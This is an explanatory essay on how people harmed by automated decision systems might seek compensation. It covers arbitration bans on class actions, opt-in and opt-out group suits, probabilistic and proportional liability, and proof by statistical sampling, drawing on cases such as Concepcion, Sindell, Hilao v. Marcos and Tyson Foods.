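Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and almost 500 that had not. This argument is weak because most applicants get rejection or silence from most employers. It would be strong if Workday compared rejection rates for older and younger applicants. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

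### Contracts that rule out class actions

Many people can't join a class action because they have already agreed not to. Contracts for phones, bank accounts and jobs often require customers or workers to take any dispute individually to *arbitration*, where a private decision-maker replaces the court.

Vincent and Liza Concepcion signed a contract like this with AT&T, which advertised free phones and then charged them $30.22 in sales tax. California's courts generally refused to enforce bans on class actions in consumer contracts when the sums were small, since such bans could let a company keep money it had taken from huge numbers of people. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal arbitration law overrode this rule. AT&T's contract was unusually generous, promising at least $7,500 to customers who won more in arbitration than the company had offered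 them, but few would arbitrate over $30. In 2018 the Court also upheld bans on collective claims in employment contracts.

If A's operator is a private insurer, one clause in its standard contract could therefore prevent a class action before any judge considers whether the claimants have a common question. A public benefits agency usually has no such contract with the people it pays.

Lawyers responded with *mass arbitration*, in which they file thousands of individual claims at once. Companies often agree to pay most of the arbitration fees to make the arrangement look fair, and these fees can exceed the amount in dispute. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with about 5,000 couriers, which would initially cost the company about $1,900 per courier. The following year Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement for customers after facing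 some 75,000 claims. If 10,000 of A's claimants filed individually at the same time and the fee were the same, the operator would owe $19 million before any hearing, for claims worth at most $2 million in total.

That is a powerful reason to settle, but it has little to do with the merit of the claims. Lawyers also have to find and sign up each client, so people who don't know about the error get nothing. Companies have since rewritten their contracts so that claims are grouped together or a few test cases are heard first, and the arbitration organizations have lowered their fees for mass filings, so the advantage may not last.

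Arbitration can also affect whether people hear about a case. Aya Healthcare, an agency for traveling nurses, wants to send a wage dispute to arbitration, but a judge paused its request until the company had notified 400,000 workers of the opt-in lawsuit. Aya argued on appeal that this forced it to solicit lawsuits against itself, according to Law360's *Aya Health Tells 9th Circ. It Needn't Seek Suits Against Itself*. If companies can resolve the arbitration question first, workers with arbitration clauses may never receive a notice.

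### Joining or leaving

An opt-out lawsuit covers everyone in the group except those who leave, while an opt-in lawsuit covers only those who join. For small losses, the choice between them can matter as much as the rules on common questions.

| System | Who sues | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| US class action for damages | One or more members of the class | Everyone who doesn't opt out |
| US age discrimination collective | One or more of the workers or applicants | People who opt in |
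| Australian representative proceeding | A member, for a group of at least seven | Everyone who doesn't opt out |
| Dutch collective action | A foundation or association | Dutch residents who don't opt out; people abroad usually have to opt in |
| EU representative action | An approved body, such as a consumer group | Each country decides, but residents of other countries have to opt in |

On the earlier figures for System A, $2 million for a class action and $140 for each claim, an opt-out case easily covers its costs, but an opt-in case breaks even only if about 14,300 of the 100,000 people join, or one in seven. A much smaller share joined the Workday case. Even if only ten million people were eligible, far fewer than Workday suggested, the 15,000 who joined are 0.15% of them. People may have missed the notice, or doubted that it applied to them, since applicants usually don't know whether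 software assessed them.

A group lawsuit is easiest to start in Australia. A federal case needs seven people whose claims arise from similar or related circumstances and raise at least one substantial common issue. The shared issues don't have to outweigh the individual ones. No judge has to approve the group in advance, though a judge can stop the case later if it is unsuitable. Clippinger's claim could probably have started there. The court might have ruled on the haggling adjustment for everyone and then decided how to value the cars. The people who sued over Robodebt used this procedure and reached a settlement for hundreds of thousands of claimants.

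The Netherlands has allowed collective claims for damages since 2020. The foundation or association that sues doesn't need to have lost anything itself, but it has to show that it is properly run and represents enough of the people affected. If several come forward, the court chooses one to lead. Because an organization sues, nobody has to find an individual whose case is typical. But the victims depend on an organization they may never have heard of, often backed by a commercial funder that will want a share of the money.

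The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved bodies sue businesses for compensation on behalf of consumers. Germany chose an opt-in system, so a German claim over a small error faces the same difficulty as the Workday case. A Dutch claim can cover every resident. The directive applies only to breaches of listed EU laws, which include the data protection rules and the AI Act. If A's operator is an insurance company, its customers might be able to use the directive. Benefit claimants and job applicants generally can't, because they aren't suing as consumers.

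Opt-out systems bind people who never heard of the case, so a poor settlement can end 100,000 claims in exchange for a few dollars each and a large fee for the lawyers. This is why US and Australian judges have to approve settlements. Someone with an unusually large loss may do better to opt out and sue alone, but can only make that choice if they receive a notice that makes clear what staying in would mean. For most people who have lost $200, the risk of a poor settlement seems worth taking.

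## Harm that appears in the statistics but not in any one person's case

Even if a court lets thousands of people sue together, they can lose because none of them can prove that the system harmed them in particular. *Statistical harm* is harm that shows up in a group's figures although nobody can tell which members suffered it. Lawyers know it mainly from cases about drugs and pollution. *Aggregation and Law* (Porat and Posner, 2012) describes a hypothetical factory whose radiation raises the number of people who get a fatal cancer from 100 a year to 125. The factory causes 25 cancers a year, but no doctor can tell which 25. Under the usual rules, all 125 patients would lose in court, even if suing were free.

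### Working out the system's share

The *attributable fraction* is the share of bad outcomes in an exposed group that would not have happened without the exposure. To calculate it, divide the rate of bad outcomes with the system by the rate without it. The result is the relative risk, or RR, and

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

For the factory, RR is 1.25 and the fraction is 20%.

Suppose an employer replaces its recruiters' first review of applications with a screening model. Of 20,000 qualified applicants, the model rejects 10,000, and the recruiters would have rejected 7,000. The relative risk of rejection is 1.43, and 3,000 people, or 30% of those rejected, wrongly missed an interview because of the model. In an American or British civil case, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Each rejected applicant can show only a 30% chance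 that the model caused theirs, so nobody recovers anything.

Suppose a hiring model rejects 10,000 applicants, and human recruiters would have rejected only 4,000 of them. The relative risk of rejection is 2.5, and the model caused 60% of the rejections. Because that is more than half, each applicant can show that the model probably caused their rejection. All 10,000 therefore recover in full, including the 4,000 whom the recruiters would have rejected anyway.

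Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the employer becomes liable once the relative risk (RR) exceeds 2. If human recruiters would have rejected 7,000 qualified people, the employer would owe nothing if its model rejected 14,000, but one more rejection would make it liable to all 14,001. Spanish courts require reasonable certainty, which some writers put at a probability of 80% or more. That would require an RR of at least 5.

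These calculations assume that the same people would have applied either way and that everything else, such as the number of vacancies, stayed the same. They also assume that both rates are known, but in practice the rates are often estimated from samples, and the estimates can be wrong.

The formula also assumes, less obviously, that the model only added rejections, so that everyone the recruiters would have turned down is among its 10,000. If the two processes disagree about whom to reject, the model has harmed more than 3,000 people. In the extreme case, their choices are unrelated, and the recruiters would have rejected 35% of any group of qualified applicants, including 3,500 of the model's 10,000. The other 6,500 lost an interview because of the model. The model also let through 3,500 people whom the recruiters would have rejected, so the totals still differ by only 3,000. Each rejected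 applicant would then have a 65% chance of having been harmed, and all 10,000 would win. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and an employer that ran both processes side by side for a month would know how far the true number exceeds it.

Under *proportional liability*, the defendant pays each possible victim the loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it, which avoids the sudden switch. The table assumes that the model only added rejections and that a lost interview costs $1,000.

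| | Recruiters would have rejected 7,000 | Recruiters would have rejected 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the model caused | $3 million | $6 million |
| More-likely-than-not rule | nothing | $10 million |
| Proportional liability | $3 million ($300 each) | $6 million ($600 each) |

Under proportional liability, the employer pays the right total in both columns, but some of the money goes to the wrong people. In the first column, the 3,000 victims together receive $900,000 for a loss of $3 million, and the other $2.1 million goes to people who lost nothing.

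### Paying by probability

Rosenberg (1984), in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*, made the classic argument for proportional liability. He pointed out that the more-likely-than-not rule often makes causation impossible to prove after a mass exposure, and that case-by-case litigation costs too much to attract lawyers. Companies that expose many people to a modest extra risk can therefore expect to pay nothing, which defeats both of tort law's main aims, deterrence and compensation.

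The main objection comes from *corrective justice*, the view that damages exist to put right a wrong between one particular person and another. As Porat and Posner describe it, each patient's case should fail because the factory probably did not injure that patient, and the other 124 patients are irrelevant. Rosenberg's later article, *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, says that deterrence is the strongest justification for such claims, and perhaps the only one. That gives tort law a different purpose rather than answering the objection. The objection seems right about the 7,000 applicants who would each collect $300 without having been wronged. It is less convincing as a reason to let the employer keep $3 million, since the employer certainly wronged 3,000 people.

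A court might reach the same total without giving up the usual standard of proof. Cohen's *Implementing Aggregation in Law* (2013) proposes a "median outcome rule", under which a court would award the median estimate of the harm the defendant caused. For one applicant with a 30% chance of having been harmed, the median is zero, so the award is the same as under the present rule. For 10,000 such applicants whose chances are independent, the number harmed is almost certain to be within 150 of 3,000, so the award is about $3 million. A judge could find that the employer more likely than not caused about that much harm, but could not identify which applicants were harmed.

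Gifford (2006) has a more practical worry. Requiring proof of individual causation also limited who could claim. Workers' compensation schemes dropped that requirement, but legislatures replaced it with statutory rules on who gets paid and for what. When courts began to allow recovery without individual proof, they did so without similar limits. With an automated system, the employer's list of rejected applicants limits who can claim, and the attributable fraction limits the total. But an RR of 1.02 gives a fraction of 2%, or $20 per applicant, and a slightly weaker batch of applicants could produce that RR on its own. Courts would need to set a minimum, which would bring back a smaller version of the cutoff at an RR of 2.

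It also matters whether the wrong recurs. Porat and Posner show that the errors of a threshold can cancel out. A defendant who faces some claims with a 40% chance of being valid and an equal number with a 60% chance pays too little on the first group and too much on the second, but about the right amount in the long run. The errors don't cancel if the same defendant faces a 30% chance every time. Levmore (1990) discusses this problem in *Probabilistic Recoveries, Restitution, and Recurring Wrongs*, as does Farber (1990) in *Recurring Misses*. A screening model is an especially clear example because it applies the same criteria to everyone for as long as the employer uses it.

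A special rule for recurring wrongs would treat similar victims differently. An applicant with a 30% chance would get $300 from a large employer but nothing from a small firm hiring for the first time. The defense of the rule is that small firms' overpayments and underpayments roughly balance as a group, while the large employer's errors all go in its favor. That is a good reason to make the large employer pay, but it may not satisfy the small firm's applicant.

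### When the victim is known but the company isn't

Courts have already moved some way toward proportional payment. The best-known example concerns DES, a synthetic estrogen that drug companies sold from 1941 to 1971 to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of the women who took it, but only after ten years or more. Judith Sindell, who had surgery for a bladder tumor, knew which drug her mother had taken, but not which of about 200 companies had made it.

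In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California first considered an earlier case in which two hunters had both fired toward the plaintiff. Nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, so the court had made each hunter liable unless he could prove that his shot had not. That rule didn't fit Sindell's case, because most makers of the drug DES were not in court, as both hunters had been. The court also decided that the companies had not formed a common plan merely by relying on one another's tests.

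The majority then adopted a new rule, *market-share liability*. Sindell had to sue companies that together made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. The judges reasoned that careless companies should bear the cost before an innocent victim does, and that the companies are better able to prevent such harm and insure against it.

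Justice Richardson, one of three dissenters, objected that a company might have to pay although it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. The majority answered that each company's payments would roughly match the harm from its own pills. A company with 20% of the market pays $200,000 toward each $1 million judgment. After 100 judgments it has paid $20 million, about what it would owe to the 20 women its own pills injured. Richardson also complained that nobody could tell what counted as a substantial share. The Supreme Court of California later held that a single company with 10% of national sales did not meet that requirement.

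Market-share liability is easier to justify than paying all 10,000 rejected applicants, because DES had harmed every woman with a valid claim. As Porat and Posner note, market-share liability aims to have defendants pay, and plaintiffs receive, what they would if everyone knew the facts, whereas paying the 125 cancer patients achieves this only for the defendant.

Market-share liability probably won't help many victims of automated decisions. Courts developed it for a drug that every company made to the same formula, where victims couldn't identify which company had made the doses they took. An employer's records normally show which vendor's tool it used. Vendors' models also aren't interchangeable as the drug was, although they often share mistakes.

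### Losing a chance

Doctors' mistakes raise the same difficulty even with one victim and one defendant. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama complained of stomach pain for several years before his doctor ordered the tests that found his cancer. He died in 1999, aged 46. The jury put his chance of survival in 1995 at 37.5%, so he would probably have died even without the doctor's delay. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court still allowed recovery for the lost chance itself, which it regarded as something of value. The jury awarded 37.5% of the $875,000 in full damages for the death, or about $328,000, according to Quimbee's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*.

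In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused, by three votes to two, to compensate a patient for a reduced chance of recovery. A doctor had told Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the nine-month delay reduced his chance of disease-free survival from 42% to 25%, according to E-Law Resources' *Gregg v Scott*. Gregg was still alive nine years after the mistake. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought that losing a 45% prospect of recovery was as real a loss as losing a 55% one. According to the law firm CMS's summary of two majority opinions, Baroness Hale feared that claims for lost chances would make personal injury law complex and unpredictable, while Lord Phillips thought Gregg's case misused statistics and preferred a robust test that produced "rough justice" to one that courts could not always apply with confidence.

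The figures are easy to misuse. If only patients who die are compensated, valuing Gregg's loss at 17% of full damages, by subtracting 25 from 42, gives too little. Out of 100 patients like him, 58 would have died anyway and 75 die after the delay, so the delay causes 17 of the 75 deaths, or 23%, which is again the attributable fraction. Awards of 17% to each of the 75 families would total less than full damages for 13 deaths.

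The lords' concerns carry less weight for a screening model, which can generate thousands of comparable decisions, than for one man's cancer. English law also compensates people more readily for lost chances to make money. Stevens (2005) highlights Baroness Hale's remark in *Gregg v Scott* that losing an economic chance is a form of economic loss. In 1911, an English court awarded damages to a woman who was wrongly deprived of the chance to win a beauty competition. A rejected job applicant is in much the same position, except that she usually has no contract with the employer and would need another legal basis for her claim.

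Massachusetts has so far limited the doctrine to medical negligence, Claims Journal reported. Its version also isn't fully proportional, because the state's model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, tells jurors to consider the lost chance only if they decide that the negligence did not cause the death. A patient who proves causation in the ordinary way still recovers full damages. Under this rule, the employer using the screening model would pay $3 million if the fraction was 30%, but $10 million if it was 60%. On average, the employer would pay for more harm than it caused.

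### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Each of these approaches requires somebody who suffered a loss. Another possibility is to treat the added risk itself as a harm to everyone exposed to it, whatever happened to them afterward. The screening model raised each qualified applicant's chance of rejection from 35% to 50%. At $1,000 per lost interview, that added risk is worth $150 per applicant. Paying all 20,000 applicants would again cost $3 million, but half of the money would go to people who got an interview.

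Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, tests the idea on a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire. She has plainly done wrong, but it is harder to say how the housemate is worse off. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that risk can be harmful because people want not to be exposed to it. Stephen Perry objects that people can want almost anything, including a risky option. John Oberdiek adds that if we consider what fully informed people would want, there is no risk, because they would already know whether the gun would fire.

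Bowen thinks Finkelstein's side can answer both objections, for example by considering what people would want if they knew the odds but not the outcome. He objects instead that we want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid harm. Someone who hopes for snow so that he can ski gains nothing from the snow if he stays at home, and the housemate similarly loses nothing from a risk that never causes harm.

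Oberdiek argues instead that imposing a risk takes away options. If someone sets a trap on a path, walking there is no longer an acceptable choice, even if nobody ever steps in the trap. Bowen replies that this can't explain what is wrong with endangering a baby, who has no such choices to lose. The account suits job applicants better, because the model closes off an opportunity. But the recruiters would have rejected most of the 10,000 anyway.

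Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that if torts require harm, risk understood as a frequency, such as the share of a group that suffers some harm, should not be a tort. That would rule out a claim based on the attributable fraction alone. The law could avoid this result by making people liable for imposing risks without calling the risks harms. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend a theory of this kind against the charge that it doesn't fit negligence law. The US Supreme Court's decision about false terrorist alerts leaves little room for such damages claims in federal court.

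Treating risk as harm seems the weakest of these arguments for compensation. It spreads the money even more thinly than proportional liability does, without giving the employer a stronger incentive to fix the model.

### Disparate impact

American discrimination law has used group statistics to identify discrimination for decades. *Disparate impact*, the theory behind *Mobley v. Workday*, doesn't require plaintiffs to show that a hiring practice changed a particular person's result. Under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, plaintiffs first show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose. Even if the employer shows this, the plaintiffs can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

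Disparate-impact law covers only some statistical harms. Suppose half of the 20,000 qualified applicants are women. If the model's 3,000 extra rejections fall evenly on both sexes, 50% of the men and 50% of the women pass, and there is no disparate impact. If all 3,000 fall on women, their pass rate drops from 65% to 35% while the men's stays at 65%. The ratio of the two rates is then 0.54, far below the regulators' four-fifths threshold. The law addresses only the second case, although the same number of people are harmed in both.

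The federal government has been abandoning the disparate impact theory since an executive order in April 2025. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator of job discrimination, unconstitutional. In the office's view, the guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). The office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related.

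On that reading, a disparity is only evidence of a hidden motive and no longer a wrong in itself. The concern about race-based decisions is serious, because an employer worried about its figures could hire to a quota. But the older test already let employers keep a practice they could justify. They could not justify a screening model that rejects qualified women by mistake, whatever its designers intended.

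Other agencies have followed. The Education Department dropped its disparate impact rule in July (ABC News, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*). The Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of the theory in August (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening out applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

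Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. They may have less data to work with, however. According to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*, the EEOC voted to propose that employers no longer have to report the demographics of their workforce. Harm that appears only in statistics can go unnoticed if nobody collects them.

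### When rerunning the decisions can name the victims

Better data can make some statistical victims identifiable, first by dividing the group. For example, all of the model's extra rejections may have fallen on applicants with a career gap. If the model rejected 4,000 of them and the recruiters would have rejected 1,000, the model caused 75% of these rejections and none of the other 6,000. Before the division, every rejected applicant had a 30% chance of having been harmed. Now only those with a career gap have a case, and it is a strong one, although 1,000 of those who recover damages would have been rejected anyway and so lost nothing.

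Rerunning the decisions can identify the people who were harmed. If the employer's earlier process was also a program, and it kept both the program and the applications, it can run the old program on the 10,000 and list the 3,000 who would have passed. This also works if the fault is a separate step that an engineer can remove, such as a penalty for career gaps. Each person on the list then has an ordinary claim for the full $1,000 that doesn't depend on a theory of probability.

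Several things can prevent this:

- The earlier process was human. Recruiters can reread old applications, but they may disagree with one another, and they will know that a lawsuit depends on the answer.
- The fault is in the training data. Engineers would have to train a new model, and training usually involves random choices. If they retrain it ten times and an applicant passes seven times, she has evidence of a 70% chance and not a definite answer.
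- The fault is in the applicant's own data. Rerunning a correct rule on a false record repeats the error. The British tax authority could reinstate thousands of Child Benefit payments automatically only because it had payroll records to check the travel data against.

Even a perfect rerun can show only who would have had an interview, not who would have got the job, because a person makes that decision. If one interview in five leads to a job worth $5,000 more to the applicant than the alternative, an interview is worth $1,000 on average. The loss in this example could be calculated this way, but compensating for it would mean paying for a lost chance.

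The rule on causation also affects whether operators keep the records needed for a rerun. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, an employer whose model has a fraction of 30% owes nothing if the victims can't be identified and $3 million if they can be identified from its logs, so it is better off without logs. At 60%, keeping logs would save it money, because it would owe $6 million to the real victims instead of $10 million to everyone. Under proportional liability, the employer owes the same amount with or without logs, so it would gain nothing by deleting them. Victims would still need someone to make the employer keep the logs, because they can't get their full $1,000 without them.

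## Proving many errors from a sample

An operator that didn't keep the program or the data can't rerun its decisions, so somebody has to reread the files. Suppose an insurer's system has denied 100,000 claims and a reviewer needs an hour for each. One person would need about 50 years to reread them all, but only ten weeks to reread 400 chosen at random.

Say 80 of the 400 denials turn out to be wrong, which is 20%. *Extrapolation* means applying that error rate to all the denials from which the sample came, which gives 20,000 errors. Another 400 files would have given a slightly different answer. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a share p found in a sample of n files is

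standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error here is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the estimate is 20,000 wrong denials, plus or minus about 3,900. At $500 each, the loss is about $10 million, and very likely between $8 million and $12 million.

The margin of error depends on the number of files reviewed and hardly at all on the total number of decisions. A sample of 400 from ten million denials would be almost as precise as a sample of 400 from a much smaller total, so the cost of sampling per decision falls as the system makes more decisions. Halving the margin requires reviewing four times as many files.

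Sampling leaves most of the victims unidentified. The reviewers have found only 80, and the other 19,920 or so are among the 99,600 unopened files. Sampling can also estimate the total loss in dollars much less accurately than the number of errors. If 1% of the victims lose $10,100 and the rest lose $100, a sample with 80 errors has a 45% chance of containing none of the large losses, and reviewers would then estimate the average loss at $100 instead of $200. They can reduce this risk by sampling the most expensive claims separately.

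### Torture claims in Hawaii

The Ninth Circuit's *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996) is the best-known American case in which a court extrapolated from a sample. Filipinos brought a class action in Hawaii against the estate of former president Ferdinand Marcos on behalf of people his forces tortured, killed or "disappeared" between 1972 and 1986. A jury found the estate liable for abuses that Marcos had ordered, or had known about and failed to stop. That left 9,541 claims to resolve that looked valid on paper.

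A computer picked 137 of the claims at random. The claimants' statistician said he would normally want 384, enough to estimate the share of valid claims to within 5 points at 95% confidence, whatever that share was. But he expected most of the claims to be valid, and a share near 100% can be estimated with the same precision from fewer cases. If 90% are valid, the formula gives about 137.

The lawyers took sworn testimony from these claimants in the Philippines, and the estate chose not to attend. When they couldn't reach a claimant, they substituted one from a reserve list, which supplied 13 of the 137. This could have biased the sample if people who were hard to find had weaker claims. A court-appointed expert, Sol Schreiber, recommended rejecting six of the sampled claims, or 4.4%, and rounded that rate up to 5% for the claims outside the sample. He then multiplied the number of claims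 left by the average award in the sample.

| | Valid claims outside the sample | Average award in the sample | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | 4,869 | $51,719 | $252 million |
| Summary execution | 3,184 | $128,515 | $409 million |
| Disappearance | 880 | $107,853 | $95 million |

Adding the awards for the sample brought the total to $767 million. The jury changed 46 of his recommendations for the sample and rejected only two claims. It still adopted his figures for everyone outside the sample, including the 5% discount, and awarded $766 million. If it had used its own rejection rate of 1.5% instead, the award would have been almost $30 million higher.

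On appeal, the estate objected only to using a sample to decide how many claims were invalid. Two of the three judges upheld the method. They reasoned that the estate had a legitimate interest in the total but not in who received it, and that holding 9,541 separate hearings would have made the case impossible. Judge Pamela Rymer dissented. She accepted that Marcos had done tremendous harm, but wrote that "the question is which people, and how much". She thought the court should not have allowed the class action if it couldn't answer that question in a real trial.

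The majority seems right about the estate, but the claimants had more reason to complain. Everyone outside the sample shared the pool for their category, so the few with invalid claims took money from the rest. A person tortured for months could also get the same amount as one tortured for a day. The judges noticed this, but no claimant had raised it.

### Asbestos claims in Texas

Judge Robert Parker of the Eastern District of Texas had over 2,000 asbestos cases waiting in Beaumont. He wrote in *Cimino v. Raymark Industries* (1990) that 448 members of the class had died waiting for trial. Trying the rest would have taken six and a half years, even at 30 cases a month.

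Under Parker's first plan, a jury would have heard evidence about 41 people, 30 of them chosen by the two sides, and set lump sums for about 3,000. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, blocked it. His second plan used a sample he found representative. Two juries decided the damages of 160 people, each with one of five diseases, and Parker gave each of the other 2,128 the average award for their disease.

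In *Cimino v. Raymark Industries* (1998), the Fifth Circuit rejected that plan as well, although the sampling was much better. Federal courts have to apply state law to state-law claims, and Texas law required each person to prove their damages and show that the defendant's asbestos had made them ill. The Constitution also guarantees a jury on such questions, and no jury had considered the 2,128 cases individually. One judge thought a proper plan could still use sampling, according to *Complex Litigation*, a University of Texas summary.

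The asbestos case differed from *Hilao* partly in its claims. Once a Filipino claimant had shown that soldiers tortured her, the first jury's verdict settled who was responsible. The asbestos victims had worked in different places, with different companies' products. *Hilao* also didn't depend on state law, and the estate argued its case badly. System A's claimants are closer to the Filipinos if one rule caused all the errors, and closer to the asbestos victims if each denial depended on a separate medical judgment.

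### "Trial by formula"

The appeals court in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* had suggested the *Hilao* method for 1.5 million women. A court would try a sample of their claims, then apply the share of valid claims and the average back pay to everyone else. All nine Supreme Court justices, including the four who dissented on the common question, rejected this method, which Justice Antonin Scalia called "Trial by Formula". Discrimination law lets an employer avoid back pay by showing a lawful reason for a particular decision, and the Court held that a class action can't take away that defense.

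In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court allowed sampling in a class action by six votes to two, though some lawyers had read its earlier ruling as the end of the practice. Workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time. The workers' expert analyzed 744 video observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in the cutting departments and about 21 in the slaughtering department. A second expert added these minutes to each worker's time sheet to see who had passed 40 hours a week and was owed overtime.

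The Court asked whether each worker could have used the same study if he had sued alone. He could have, because the workers did similar jobs and wage law lets employees rely on reasonable estimates when their employer has failed to keep proper records. By contrast, a woman suing Wal-Mart alone could not have won with evidence about how a different manager had treated somebody else.

This test is hard for System A's claimants to meet. A claimant who sued alone and showed only that 20% of denials were wrong would lose, so the class couldn't rely on that figure to prove each member's case either. The sample would help more if the reviewers could identify a type of denial that was nearly always wrong. It would also help if the operator had failed to keep logs that the law required.

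The Tyson verdict left unclear which workers should be paid. The experts' averages implied damages of $6.7 million, but the jury awarded about $2.9 million. The jury evidently thought the averages were too high, but it didn't state its own figures, so nobody knew which workers had still worked more than 40 hours a week by its count. Chief Justice John Roberts doubted that the trial court could find a way to pay only the people who were owed money.

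The law professor Alexandra Lahav defended trial by formula in 2012, mainly on grounds of equality. Juries can award very different sums to people with similar injuries, whereas basing awards on a well-designed sample gives them similar sums. Judges and lawyers already settle mass disputes informally using the results of a few test trials, often not chosen at random. Lahav would prefer that they do this openly and rigorously.

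One objection to sampling is that due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, should let defendants contest every claim against them and give each claimant an individual hearing. This objection is weak for an operator that can contest the sampled decisions and the method, because a random sample is about as likely to understate what it owes as to overstate it. The objection is stronger for the people who lost most, because an average award would undercompensate them unless they opted out and sued alone.

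### Blue buses and gatecrashers

Courts are even warier of using statistics alone against one person. Philosophers and lawyers discuss this with two invented cases. In the first, a bus injures a pedestrian at night, and the only evidence of who ran it is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. In the second, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. The organizer picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price of a ticket. Blue Bus is 80% likely to be responsible and the spectator is 50.1% likely not to have paid, yet most people think neither should have to pay. They would be more willing to hold Blue Bus liable based on the testimony of an eyewitness who was right 80% of the time.

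David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) attribute the difference to what they call sensitivity. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the buses. They argue that sensitivity matters to the law because of incentives. If the organizer can win against spectators whether or not they paid, they have no reason to buy tickets.

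A sample of System A's decisions passes this test as evidence about the operator's total. If A had made half as many errors, the reviewers would have found about half as many, and the operator would have owed less. The sample fails as evidence about a single file the reviewers didn't open, because the 20% figure would be the same whether that denial was right or wrong. This is a good reason to use a sample to set what an operator owes. It also counts against any scheme that does the reverse, as Robodebt did when it used average income to decide what individuals owed.

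### Medicare overpayments

Public agencies don't usually have to convince a jury. Medicare, the US health program mainly for older people, has recovered money by extrapolating from samples since at least 1972. The D.C. Circuit's *Chaves County Home Health Service v. Sullivan* (1991) concerned three home care providers suspected of billing for services that Medicare didn't cover. Auditors reviewed 320 of one provider's 10,000 or more paid claims and demanded over $1.5 million.

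The providers complained that they couldn't appeal against denials outside the sample because nobody had told them which claims those were. The judges replied that no claims outside the sample had been denied, and that the demand was only "a monetized estimate of the scope of a provider's overcharges". A provider could still contest each sampled claim, attack the statistics, or prove that enough of its other claims were valid to make the estimate impossible. The three providers had already reduced their bills by contesting sampled claims.

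The judges called the question close and deferred to the agency's reading of an unclear statute, which courts have not had to do since a 2024 Supreme Court decision. That change probably matters little here, because Congress regulated extrapolation after the judges ruled. Under the U.S. Code, Medicare's contractors may extrapolate only if there is "a sustained or high level of payment error", or if they have tried and failed to teach the provider to bill correctly.

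Auditors also give providers the benefit of the doubt. Under the manual of Fallon Health Weinberg, a health plan that says it follows federal policy, investigators are to demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval, which the true overpayment has a 90% chance of exceeding. In the example of the 100,000 denials, the insurer would owe $8.7 million instead of $10 million. If only 100 files were reviewed, it would owe $7.4 million, so whoever is claiming the money has good reason to review more.

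A small sample may be rejected on appeal. In a case described in a decision by HHS, the federal health department, auditors found overpayments in 12 of 30 claims, or 40%, plus or minus about 18 percentage points. A judge found the sampling poorly documented and allowed Medicare to recover only those 12 overpayments. The agency challenged the ruling.

These sampling procedures help the government recover money it paid by mistake. Patients have no equivalent procedure for recovering what an insurer wrongly refused to pay, although the arithmetic would be the same.

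### Charging states for errors in food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor households in the US buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much they get, and until now the federal government has paid for the benefits. Under a 2025 law, states that make too many errors will have to pay part of the cost from October 2027. *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the cost-sharing tiers, and *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) counts the states in each tier using fiscal 2025 figures.

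| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Nothing | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | Nothing at first, then 15% | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

States can use their 2026 rate for the first year if it is lower. Under the temporary exemption in the bottom row, a state with a rate of 13.4% may pay nothing at first, while a state with a rate of 13.3% pays 15%.

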